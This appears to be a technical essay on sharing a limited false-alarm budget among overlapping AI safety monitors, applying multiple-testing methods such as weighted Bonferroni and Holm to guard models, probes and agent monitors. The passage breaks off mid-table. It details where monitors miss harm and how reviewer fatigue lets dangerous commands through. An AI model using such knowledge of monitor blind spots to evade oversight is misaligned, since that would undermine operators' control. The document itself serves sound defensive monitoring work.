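# Sharing a False-Alarm Budget among Overlapping AI Safety Monitors

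## Why several monitors share one budget of false alarms

An AI safety monitor is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for danger and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The alarm may block the item, warn a user or open a case for a human reviewer. Companies that run large AI models often put several monitors on the same traffic because no single monitor catches everything. Each monitor also raises false alarms on harmless items, and these all use up the same limited supply of review hours or user patience. The operator has to divide that supply among monitors that partly repeat each other's work. Much of the theory for doing this comes from statistics, and some of the best measurements come from fields outside AI. No published study appears to test a complete scheme for dividing the budget on AI monitors.

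### What the monitors are

The most familiar kind of monitor is the guard model, a separate language model that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that the guard chooses between two words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and that rescaling its raw preference for each word gives two probabilities that sum to one. They tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them generally overconfident, so a score of 0.9 can't be taken as a 90% chance of harm. Even for the best of them, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 11 percentage points on average. An operator therefore has to count alarms on real traffic to learn how many alarms a threshold will produce.

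A probe is a small classifier that learns to separate harmful from harmless text using the monitored model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe costs very little to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put this at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model make the same judgment. Google DeepMind's work on probes for cyberattack requests informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

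Monitors for agents, AI systems that run commands and use software tools on someone's behalf, often have to judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors that run on the same session of the company's coding agent. One is a language model that looks at the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, and decides whether the user authorised it. The other is a probe that looks for planted instructions in the files and web pages the agent reads.

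There is a good reason to combine different kinds of monitors. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested three guard models on pairs of agent records with identical messages and an identical final action. The records differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which made one of them unsafe. The guards' verdicts identified the unsafe record no better than chance, but a probe, a simple readout of the guards' own activations, ranked the unsafe record higher in up to 94% of pairs. An operator who runs both a guard and a probe can therefore expect to catch more unsafe behavior, but will also get two streams of false alarms.

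### What a threshold trades

Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it flag more items, both harmful and harmless. At any threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful items the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the same definition of the false-alarm rate and treats it as a risk to control when setting the threshold.

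Anthropic's coding monitor illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Its first stage, a quick filter instructed to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 from real sessions. A slower second stage then reconsidered whatever the first had flagged, which lowered false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage thus removed 95% of the false alarms and lost about a tenth of the detections. These changes don't come only from moving a threshold, because the second stage also reasons before it answers, and 52 cases is a small sample.

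Developers who put monitors in front of paying users tend to make false alarms their first concern when setting thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use.

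### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones when harmful items are rare. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose a service handles a million items a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. Each day the monitor catches eight of the harmful items and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Less than 1% of its alarms are real, and reviewing a day's alarms at five minutes each takes 84 hours.

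In general, let p be the share of items that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

When p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless f is tiny too. Better detection hardly helps. Detecting every harmful item would raise the number of true alarms from 8 to 10 a day and leave the 1,000 false alarms unchanged. To make half of the alarms true at 80% detection, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 8 in a million, less than a hundredth of the current rate.

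Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection, where the same arithmetic applies, is useful only if the false-alarm rate is low. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), it was still unclear two decades later how low the rate had to be, and most machine-learning detectors still flagged roughly one harmless event in a hundred.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied three families of monitor to public benchmarks of AI agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent read and did during a task, and each one in these benchmarks is labeled safe or unsafe. The main study had four settings, each pairing a benchmark with a monitor, and 510 alarms for evaluation. Of these, 239 were false alarms, raised on trajectories labeled safe. The share of false alarms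 ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four settings. A larger follow-up used a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | Alarms on safe trajectories | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard (4B) | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
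| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG (4B) | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the high shares of false alarms to a preference for sensitivity. To avoid missing harm, monitors often use permissive thresholds or criteria broad enough to include borderline cases. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because the share of alarms that are false (which the paper once mislabels a "false-positive rate") also depends heavily on how many of the cases are harmful. For the 4B version of AgentDoG, 45.4% of alarms were false on TraceSafe, compared with 8.8% on Agent-SafetyBench. The drop could come from a different mix of safe and unsafe cases or from easier safe cases, and we can't separate the two effects using the alarm counts alone.

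Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) deliberately made about half of *ATBench* harmful, with 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories, and they state that it does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely. The 4B AgentDoG caught 88.9% of the unsafe trajectories, and 59.2% of its alarms were correct. It therefore raised alarms on about 305 of the 503 safe trajectories, a false-alarm rate of roughly 61%. Even with this high rate, only about 41% of its alarms were false, because about half the trajectories were unsafe. With the same detection and false-alarm rates and one harmful trajectory in a thousand, more than 99.8% of alarms would be false.

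Raising the monitors' thresholds would not have helped much in Yan and colleagues' four settings. When they ranked the alarms by the monitors' own danger scores, 50 of the 104 alarms in the lowest-scoring fifth were false, compared with about 49 expected in a random draw of the same size. A higher threshold would therefore have removed real alarms at nearly the same rate as false ones. The ranking method that Yan and colleagues developed found 65 false alarms in the same number of reviews, so there was some information for telling false alarms from real ones that the danger scores did not contain.

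### One budget for all the monitors

Someone usually has to review an alarm before dismissing it, and people get worse at reviewing as they do more of it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, lists overwhelmed human oversight among the harms of a high false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, swapped a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Permission prompts are not monitor alarms, and most concern routine commands that no monitor had flagged. But a reviewer who sees 125 false alarms for every true one is in a similar position and may dismiss the true one. Too many false alarms may therefore lead to missed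 detections as well as take up reviewers' time.

Some false alarms are less disruptive than others. When Anthropic's coding monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The system brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the number of false alarms it can absorb without interrupting them is still limited.

The false-alarm budget is the highest combined false-alarm rate, or number of false alarms per day, that the operator accepts from all monitors together. The combined false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items on which at least one monitor raises an alarm, counting each item once. (Counting once assumes that the software merges two alarms on the same item into one case. If two teams each open the item, the operator pays twice.) For two monitors with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, where f₁₂ is the share of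 harmless items that both flag,

combined rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂.

Suppose both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and check the same million harmless items a day. If they flag exactly the same harmless items, the second monitor adds no false alarms, and the combined rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 false alarms a day. If they never flag the same harmless item, the combined rate is 0.2%, or 2,000 a day. If they are independent, so that a false alarm from one doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other, it is 0.1999%, or 1,999 a day.

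Independence therefore saves one alarm a day. When false-alarm rates are this low, the combined rate of monitors with unrelated mistakes is almost the sum of their individual rates. It falls well below that sum only if the monitors tend to err on the same items. With ten monitors at 0.1% each, the combined rate could be anything from 0.1% to 1%, and independence would put it at 0.996%. An operator who doesn't know how much the false alarms overlap can guarantee staying within the budget by dividing it equally among the monitors, which is the Bonferroni rule from statistics.

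An operator can measure the combined false-alarm rate fairly easily. When harm is rare, nearly every flagged item is harmless. In the worked case, the monitor flags 1,008 items a day, and treating them all as false alarms overstates the rate by less than 1%. An operator can therefore run all the monitors over the same ordinary traffic and count the distinct items they flag. Measuring detection is much harder because it requires harmful examples with reliable labels, and Anthropic had 52 of those from real sessions.

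The operator must choose a threshold for each monitor so that together they catch as much harm as possible, with severe harms counting more than mild ones, while the combined false-alarm rate stays within the budget. A harmful item counts once, no matter how many monitors flag it. Setting a threshold so high that a monitor never raises an alarm is the same as switching it off, so the operator also chooses which monitors to run by setting thresholds.

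Suppose the false-alarm budget is 0.1%, and monitor A, using all of it, catches 8 of the day's 10 harmful items. To make room for monitor B, the operator tightens each to a 0.05% false-alarm rate, where A catches 7 and B catches 6. Whether adding B helps depends on which 6 it catches. If they include 2 that A misses, the pair catches 9. If A also catches all 6, the pair catches only 7, and the operator would have done better to use A alone, which caught 8.

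A budget of this kind limits false alarms per harmless item. A limit on the share of alarms that are false would instead allow more false alarms when there are more true ones. If at most half of all alarms may be false, 8 false alarms are allowed on a day with 8 true ones, and 800 are allowed during an attack that produces 800 true ones. On a day with no harm at all, a single alarm breaks the limit. The reviewers' working hours don't vary with the number of true alarms. If several monitors share the limit, one that catches 500 crude, obvious attacks allows another to raise 500 false alarms.

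The false-alarm rate per harmless item depends only on the thresholds and the harmless traffic, so the operator can set it before knowing how much harmful traffic will arrive. But if traffic doubles and the review team stays the same size, the operator has to halve the rate.

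## Weighted Bonferroni: giving some monitors more of the budget

The Bonferroni rule comes from multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with running many tests at once. A genetic study may test a million positions in the genome for a link to one disease, so even a tiny false-positive rate per test produces some false positives. Similarly, each monitor tests the hypothesis that an item is harmless, and an alarm rejects that hypothesis. In statistical terms, a false alarm is a type I error and a missed detection is a type II error, a correspondence that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also uses.

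The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection in a group of tests. Here the group is all the monitors that read one item. Any alarm on a harmless item is false, so for such an item the family-wise error rate is the combined false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one monitor flags it. Any method that caps the family-wise error rate at α therefore caps the combined false-alarm rate at α too. A geneticist runs the whole group of tests once and often accepts a 5% chance of a false result, but an operator repeats the group for every item, so the budget determines how many false alarms to expect each day.

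Monitors score items on different scales, so it helps to convert each score to a p-value, the share of harmless items that score at least as high. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.001 flags one harmless item in a thousand. The operator can estimate p-values from a sample of harmless traffic. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used such estimates to combine several statistics for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, with a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

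### Why any weights that average one keep the budget

Suppose m monitors share a budget α. Under the equal split, each raises an alarm when its p-value is at most α/m. Weighted Bonferroni multiplies each monitor's share by a weight, so that monitor j raises an alarm when

pⱼ ≤ wⱼα/m.

The weights can't be negative and must average one. With two monitors and a budget of 0.2%, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give false-alarm rates of 0.15% and 0.05%. Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, give a one-line proof that this keeps the budget. For a harmless item,

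chance of any alarm ≤ w₁α/m + … + wₘα/m = α × (average weight) = α.

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on each other. Dobriban, Fortney and colleagues (2015) point out in *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* that this sum is also the expected number of alarms on a harmless item. The budget therefore holds even if two monitors flag the same item and two teams each open it.

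The operator has to fix the weights before seeing the item's scores. Otherwise the operator could give the whole budget to whichever monitor scored the item highest.

The proof also assumes that a monitor gets one chance to flag each unit the budget counts, but agent monitors often get more. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that read the activations of AI agents. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and makes ten independent checks per task, it flags about 40% of harmless tasks. If the checks aren't independent, the rate per task can be anything from 5% to 50%. An operator whose budget counts tasks can apply Bonferroni again by dividing each monitor's share among its checks.

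Small shares are hard to verify. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence, 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. A monitor with a tenth of an equal share therefore needs about ten times as much harmless data to set its threshold as a monitor with an equal share.

### The best weights for monitors of known strength

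Any weights that average one stay within the false-alarm budget, so the operator can pick the ones that catch the most harm. Wasserman and Roeder worked out those weights for scores that follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Each monitor's scores are scaled so that harmless items average 0 and harmful items average ξ, the monitor's signal strength, both with a standard deviation of 1. A random harmful item outscores a random harmless one about 98% of the time when ξ is 3, but only about 64% of the time when ξ is 0.5.

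Let Q(t) be the area under the standard normal curve above t. A monitor with threshold t has a false-alarm rate of Q(t) and a detection rate of Q(t − ξ). Suppose for now that each monitor watches its own threat and that all the threats are equally common. The operator wants to maximise the sum of the detection rates while keeping the sum of the false-alarm rates equal to α.

Lowering a threshold slightly adds false alarms in proportion to the height of the harmless curve at t, and detections in proportion to the height of the harmful curve there. The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, and for normal curves it equals

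exp(ξt − ξ²/2).

If two monitors had different ratios, the operator could tighten the one with the lower ratio, loosen the other by the same number of false alarms, and catch more harm. At the best split, all the ratios must therefore be equal. Writing their common value as exp(c) and solving for the threshold gives

t = ξ/2 + c/ξ.

The budget determines c, because only one value makes the false-alarm rates add up to α. Each monitor's weight is its false-alarm rate at the resulting threshold divided by an equal share of the budget, α/m, which gives (m/α) × Q(ξ/2 + c/ξ). *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) traces the result to work by Emil Spjøtvoll in 1972.

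Threats are rarely equally common or equally bad. Let vⱼ be the share of all harmful items that belong to monitor j's threat, multiplied by a severity score if the operator has one. The aim is now to maximise the sum of vⱼQ(tⱼ − ξⱼ), and the same argument shows that v times the likelihood ratio must be equal across the monitors. The threshold becomes

tⱼ = ξⱼ/2 + (c − ln vⱼ)/ξⱼ,

so a common or severe threat gets a lower threshold. Weighting tests by importance is an old idea, which *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016) credits to Benjamini and Hochberg in 1997.

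The equal-ratio condition doesn't depend on normal curves. If each monitor's likelihood ratio rises with its score, an operator could measure how many detections each monitor gains per extra false alarm and set the thresholds to make those numbers equal. This would be safer than estimating ξ from a general measure of ranking quality. One of Gao's monitors, for high-stakes inputs, ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 95.7% of the time. Under the normal model, that implies a strength of about 2.4 and a detection rate of about 78% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor detected 64.2% at the threshold Gao had set for 5%. Gao sets thresholds cautiously, which may explain part of the gap. But another monitor, with a ranking score of 92.2%, detected none of 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting, and caution alone is unlikely to explain that.

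### When weighting matters

For example, two monitors with strengths 3 and 4 might watch separate, equally common threats and share a budget of 0.2%. The equal split gives each monitor a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a threshold of 3.09. The monitor of strength 3 catches 46.4% of its threat and the monitor of strength 4 catches 81.9%, so together they catch 64.1% of all harmful items.

At these thresholds the likelihood ratio is 118 for the weaker monitor and 78 for the stronger one, so the operator should move some of the budget to the weaker one. The ratios are equal, at about 101, when c is 4.61. The weaker monitor then has a false-alarm rate of 0.119% and the stronger one 0.081%, which correspond to weights of 1.19 and 0.81. Their detection rates are 48.5% and 80.1%, and the overall detection rate is 64.3%.

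That catches two more of every thousand harmful items, which is hardly worth the trouble. But the operator can still use the likelihood ratio to work out how many extra false alarms come with each extra detection. If a million items a day include ten harmful ones, five from each threat, loosening either monitor adds about 2,000 false alarms for each extra detection.

The weaker monitor gets more of the budget, which may seem odd. The next table keeps c at 4.61 and shows what the formula would give monitors of other strengths.

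| Strength ξ | Threshold | False alarms per million harmless items | Share of its threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.11 | 0.2 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 3.31 | 470 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 3.04 | 1,190 | 48.5% |
| 4 | 3.15 | 810 | 80.1% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 310 | 94.3% |
| 6 | 3.77 | 80 | 98.7% |

A very weak monitor gets almost none of the budget because loosening its threshold adds false alarms and hardly any detections. A very strong monitor also gets little because it catches nearly everything even at a strict threshold. The largest share goes to a monitor of strength √(2c), about 3.04 here. Its threshold equals its strength, so it catches exactly half of its threat.

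If a monitor of strength 0.5 replaces the one of strength 3, the equal split still gives it half the budget, but it catches only 0.5% of its threat, and the pair catches 41.2% of all harmful items. The optimal split gives almost all of the 0.2% budget to the strong monitor, which then catches 86.9% of its threat. The total rises by 2.3 percentage points to 43.5%, a gain more than ten times the earlier one. Almost all of the weak monitor's threat, which is half of the harmful items, still gets through, and the only remedy is a better monitor for that threat.

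Differences in how common the threats are can matter more than differences in monitor strength. If the monitors again have strengths 3 and 4, but 90% of harmful items belong to the weaker monitor's threat, the equal split catches 50.0% of harmful items. The optimal split gives 92% of the budget to the weaker monitor and catches 55.0%.

Weighting also helps when many of the tests are useless. Dobriban and colleagues considered a large set of tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, in which some tests had the same strength and the rest had none. If fewer than 40% of the tests had any strength, optimal weights raised detection by at least half for most strengths between 0.25 and 2.5. In some cases they raised it three- or fourfold.

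Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured a similar effect on hospital data. They were looking for a rule to silence false heart-rhythm alarms and divided a 5% chance of error equally among the candidate rules. With 885 candidates, 1 of 15 runs certified a rule on held-out data at their main safety limit. With a simpler set of 59 candidates, which left out one criterion, 6 of 15 runs did. Each added candidate makes the equal share smaller, as each added monitor would, although they were choosing among rules rather than running monitors side by side.

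### Bad weights usually cost little, but good weights can jump

Operators never know the strengths exactly. Wasserman and Roeder found that wrong weights reduce detection only a little, especially when a few tests get large weights and the rest stay close to one. Suppose there are 1,000 tests with a family-wise error rate of 5%, and a real effect that an equally weighted test would detect half the time. By their formulas, giving one test ten times the weight of the others raises its detection rate to about 72% if the effect is in that test. If the effect is in one of the other tests, the rate drops only to 49.9%, because the reduction in weight is spread over 999 tests.

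This protection is much weaker when there are only a few monitors. Suppose five monitors each catch half of their own threat at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Tripling one monitor's share of the budget halves each of the other four shares. The favored monitor's detection rate rises to 63%, but the others fall to 42% each. If the five threats are equally common, total detection drops from 50% to 46%.

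Wasserman and Roeder also studied the worst case for weights that aren't concentrated on a few tests. Even badly chosen weights typically did as well as equal weights or better, except where the effects were so large that both methods detected most of them. In one of their settings, where 1% of the tests have a real effect and the analyst mistakes another 10% for real ones, the worst loss of detection is about 10%. But equal weights are easy to beat in that setting because they put 99% of the budget on tests with nothing to find. Most safety monitors presumably detect something, so the equal split is harder to beat. In the example with strengths 3 and 4, swapping the two optimal weights by mistake lowers detection from 64.1% to 63.6%, a bigger loss than the gain from using the right weights.

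Robertson and Jaki (2025), in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*, found a similar pattern in simulated drug trials when they used the results of one trial to weight the tests in the next. With two treatments, this raised the chance of confirming at least one effective treatment in both trials by up to 7.5 percentage points. Weighting did worse than equal shares only when the stronger and weaker treatments changed places between the trials, and then it lost up to 6.3 points. An operator runs the same risk when a monitor that was strong against last month's attacks is weak against this month's.

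A tiny change in the strengths can greatly change the optimal weights. In Wasserman and Roeder's example, 100 of 1,000 tests have a strength of 9.8 and the rest have a strength of zero, so each of the 100 gets a weight of 10. If another 100 tests have a strength of 0.03 instead of zero, the weight on each strong test falls from 10 to 0.00999, and nearly all of the budget moves to tests that can barely detect anything.

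Wasserman and Roeder don't consider the instability serious, because tests of strength 9.8 find practically everything at either weight. It is more of a problem for monitors. The formula always uses the whole budget, and in this example it uses nearly all of it where an alarm is only about 1.1 times as likely on a harmful item as on a harmless one. In a genetic study, the budget is a permitted chance of error, and using all of it has no further downside. But false alarms from monitors take up reviewers' time, so an operator would do better to set a minimum exchange rate and leave some of the budget unused.

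Two other methods make the weights less extreme. Dobriban and colleagues treat each strength as uncertain, which pulls extreme weights toward a common value when the uncertainty is moderate. Roeder and Wasserman suggest mixing 1% or 5% of the average weight into every weight, so that no test has zero weight. Estimating the strengths from data creates further problems.

### Schemes that pass budget on

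Several refinements of weighted Bonferroni reassign one test's share of the error budget to others. The best known is Sture Holm's 1979 method. Li and Guo (2026) describe the weighted version in *Weighted Holm Procedures*. It divides each p-value by its weight and starts with the test that has the smallest result. If that test rejects, the method removes it and divides its share among the remaining tests in proportion to their weights. It repeats this until a test does not reject. Like weighted Bonferroni, it controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the tests.

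In one of Li and Guo's examples, three tests have weights in the ratio 1:2:3, p-values of 0.01, 0.014 and 0.3, and a total budget of 5%. Weighted Bonferroni sets their cutoffs at 0.0083, 0.0167 and 0.025, so only the test with p = 0.014 rejects. Holm's method then passes that test's share to the other two, which raises the cutoff for the test with p = 0.01 to 0.0125, so it rejects too.

Passing on the share is safe because the family-wise error rate depends only on whether any false rejection occurs. If the rejection was correct, that test can no longer produce a false one, and if it was wrong, the error has already happened and further errors don't count again. A test releases its share only if it rejects, so a monitor that raises no alarm has no share to pass on.

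Holm's method is therefore no better than weighted Bonferroni for deciding which items to review. Its first step compares the smallest value of p/w with α/m, which is exactly the weighted Bonferroni test. If no monitor passes, the method stops without an alarm. It redistributes the budget only after a monitor has passed, when the item is already going to a reviewer. Both methods therefore flag the same items and have the same detection rates and combined false-alarm rates.

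Passing budget on could help if different alarms led to different responses, such as sending cyberattack alarms to one team and biological threat alarms to another. But Holm's method doesn't cap the expected number of false alarms, so an operator who pays for each team's review separately could go over budget.

Frank Bretz and colleagues generalised the idea in 2009 by drawing the tests as a graph, and Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, explain and extend it. Each test is a node with its own share of the budget, and an arrow from one test to another carries the fraction that moves if the first rejects. *graphMTP* (2026) gives the update as

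new share of j = old share of j + (share of r) × (fraction on the arrow from r to j),

where r is the test that has just rejected. The method then removes r and redraws the arrows so that budget which would have flowed through r still reaches the other tests, by a formula that *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) writes out in full. The order of the rejections doesn't affect the final result.

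Holm's method is one such graph. Another gives some tests none of the budget at the start. An operator could use it to let a monitor that identifies the type of attack raise an alarm only after a general monitor has flagged the item. The first alarm still has to pass a weighted Bonferroni test with the starting shares, so these graphs can't flag any additional items either.

The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg method can flag items that weighted Bonferroni misses. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. Roquain and van de Wiel (2009), in *Optimal weighting for false discovery rate control*, define it as a procedure that sorts the values of p/w from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most αr/m, and rejects every test up to that point. With two equally weighted monitors and a 0.2% budget, it flags an item if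 either p-value is at most 0.1% or both are at most 0.2%.

If the monitors' false alarms are independent, the additional rule flags one more harmless item in a million. That is the one alarm a day left unused under the equal split, so the method uses exactly the whole budget. The guarantee that Roquain and van de Wiel cite requires independence. If the false alarms overlap in an unfavorable way, the combined false-alarm rate in this example could reach 0.3%.

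An operator could instead apply the method to a whole day's scores at once. The thresholds would then loosen as the number of alarms grew, which is a problem with any limit on the share of alarms that are false. Roquain and van de Wiel show that the best weights favor stronger tests when there are few rejections and weaker tests when there are many, so no fixed set of weights is best for both quiet and busy days.

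### Duplicate catches count twice

The optimal-weight formula adds up each monitor's detections. This is correct when the monitors watch for separate threats, but the formula counts a harmful item twice if two monitors catch it.

Suppose an operator installs two identical copies of a monitor of strength 3 and gives each a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each copy catches 46.4% of the threat, and because both catch the same part of it, the pair also catches 46.4%. The formula adds the two rates and gives 92.8%. The copies also raise the same false alarms, which leaves half of the 0.2% budget unused. A single copy with the whole budget would catch 54.8%.

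Robertson and Jaki's formula comes closer to what the operator wants, because it maximises the chance that at least one test detects a real effect. It adds a term to each threshold that grows as the other tests become more likely to succeed, so a monitor gets less budget if others will probably catch the item. But the formula assumes that the tests succeed or fail independently, so it would estimate that the two identical copies catch 71% of the threat, still far above the true 46.4%.

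## Counting only new detections and new false alarms

The operator can avoid this double counting by judging each monitor only on the harmful and harmless items that it alone flags.

### Overlap on harmful items and overlap on harmless items

If two monitors have detection rates d₁ and d₂ and both flag a share d₁₂ of the harmful items, together they catch

d₁ + d₂ − d₁₂.

The combined false-alarm rate has the same form, f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* splits the shared part into the overlap expected by chance and a covariance, with one covariance for sick patients and another for healthy ones. For monitors, this gives

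d₁₂ = d₁d₂ + covariance on harmful items,
f₁₂ = f₁f₂ + covariance on harmless items.

A covariance is zero if the monitors are independent and positive if they tend to flag the same items. Neither covariance determines the other, so the operator has to measure both.

An added monitor helps more if it catches harmful items the other monitors miss and its false alarms fall on harmless items they already flag. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the same effect for pairs of medical tests where one positive result is enough for a diagnosis. The pair detects more disease if the tests are negatively correlated among sick patients, and it clears more healthy people if the tests are positively correlated among healthy ones.

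Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 harmful test cases and raises 1,000 false alarms on a million harmless items. Monitor B has the same rates. B could add 45 new detections or only 5, and 900 new false alarms or only 100, depending on how many of each it shares with A.

| Overlap on harmful cases | Overlap on harmless items | New detections | New false alarms | New false alarms per new detection |
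|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 45 | 100 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 45 | 900 | 20 |
| High | High | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| High | Low | 5 | 900 | 180 |

The best and worst cases differ by a factor of 81, although B's own detection and false-alarm rates never change. The middle two rows have the same ratio, but the larger of the two additions would exceed the limit of an operator with room for only 100 more false alarms.

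When the overlap on harmful cases is high, B catches only 5 of the 50 cases that A misses. Its detection rate is 50% overall but 10% on these cases, which are the ones the operator needs B to catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in COVID-19 testing. If two tests are positively dependent, the second has a lower detection rate among infected people who tested negative on the first than it has overall.

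Monitors built from similar models probably overlap on both harmful and harmless items. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, and found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. An operator could use a measure like theirs to compare monitors, but should compute it separately for harmful and harmless items, because a single number would mix shared misses, which let harm through, with shared false alarms, which use less of the budget than separate ones.

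### The condition for the best thresholds

Suppose the operator lowers monitor j's threshold t slightly. The newly flagged items score just below t. Let hⱼ be the density of harmful items at that score (the height of the harmful curve) and gⱼ the density of harmless ones. Other monitors already flag some of these items. Let Hⱼ be the chance that no other monitor flags a harmful item with this score, and Gⱼ the same chance for a harmless item.

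Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount ε then adds ε × hⱼHⱼ to the combined detection rate and ε × gⱼGⱼ to the combined false-alarm rate. The ratio of the two gains is

rⱼ = hⱼHⱼ / (gⱼGⱼ).

As with separate threats, every monitor with a share of the budget must have the same ratio at the best thresholds. A monitor that can't reach this common value at any threshold gets no budget.

The exchange rate is the number of new detections per new false alarm. It equals r times the number of harmful items per harmless item in the traffic. The second factor is the same for all monitors, so monitors with the same ratio r have the same exchange rate.

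The ratio is H/G times the likelihood ratio h/g, which determined the optimal weights for separate threats. When the threats are separate and the monitors share few false alarms, H and G are both close to one, and the condition reduces to the earlier one. When the monitors watch the same threat, H/G can reverse the allocation.

In this example, the monitors of strengths 3 and 4 again share a budget of 0.2%, but now watch the same threat. Their scores are assumed to be independent among harmful items and among harmless ones. Under an equal split, the likelihood ratio is 118 for the weaker monitor and 78 for the stronger one. Counting only new detections and new false alarms lowers the weaker monitor's ratio to 21, because the stronger one misses only 18% of the harmful items. It lowers the stronger monitor's ratio to 42, because the weaker one misses 54%. The operator should therefore move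 budget to the stronger monitor, whereas with separate threats the weaker one should get more.

The ratios are equal, at about 30, when the weaker monitor has a weight of 0.55 and the stronger one has a weight of 1.45. The pair then catches 90.7% of the harmful items, compared with 90.3% under the equal split. With the weights that were best for separate threats, 1.19 and 0.81, the pair catches 89.8%, which is worse than the equal split. The weaker monitor is still worth running, because the stronger one would catch only 86.9% if it had the whole budget.

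This calculation uses each monitor's overall miss rate for H, which is correct only under independence. In general, H refers to items that score right at monitor j's threshold. Harmful items that barely trip one monitor may be harder than average for the others to catch, in which case H is larger than the value calculated from overall miss rates.

Each monitor's H and G depend on the other monitors' thresholds, so the operator has to solve for all the thresholds together. Engineers face the same problem with networks of radar or sonar sensors that each send a decision to a central station. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997), Viswanathan and Varshney explain that optimising each sensor while holding the others fixed gives conditions that the best solution must meet, but other solutions may meet them too. For example, if monitors A and B are near-duplicates, running A alone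 and running B alone can both satisfy these conditions, so the operator has to compare their total detections.

Dependence between the sensors makes the problem much harder. The best rule for a sensor may no longer be a threshold on its own likelihood ratio, and Viswanathan and Varshney call the general problem intractable. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) reports that there is still no general solution a computer can find in reasonable time. But the general problem is to search over every rule a sensor could apply to its raw data. An operator whose monitors already produce scores only has to choose thresholds, and can compare them by counting new detections and new false alarms.

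For example, loosening monitor A by one step makes it flag 30 more harmful test cases and 40 more harmless items, but other monitors already flag 24 of those harmful cases and 10 of those harmless items. Loosening monitor C makes it flag 9 more harmful cases and 20 more harmless items, none of which other monitors already flag.

| Step | Harmful cases flagged | New detections | Harmless items flagged | New false alarms | Raw ratio | Marginal ratio |
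|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen A | 30 | 6 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
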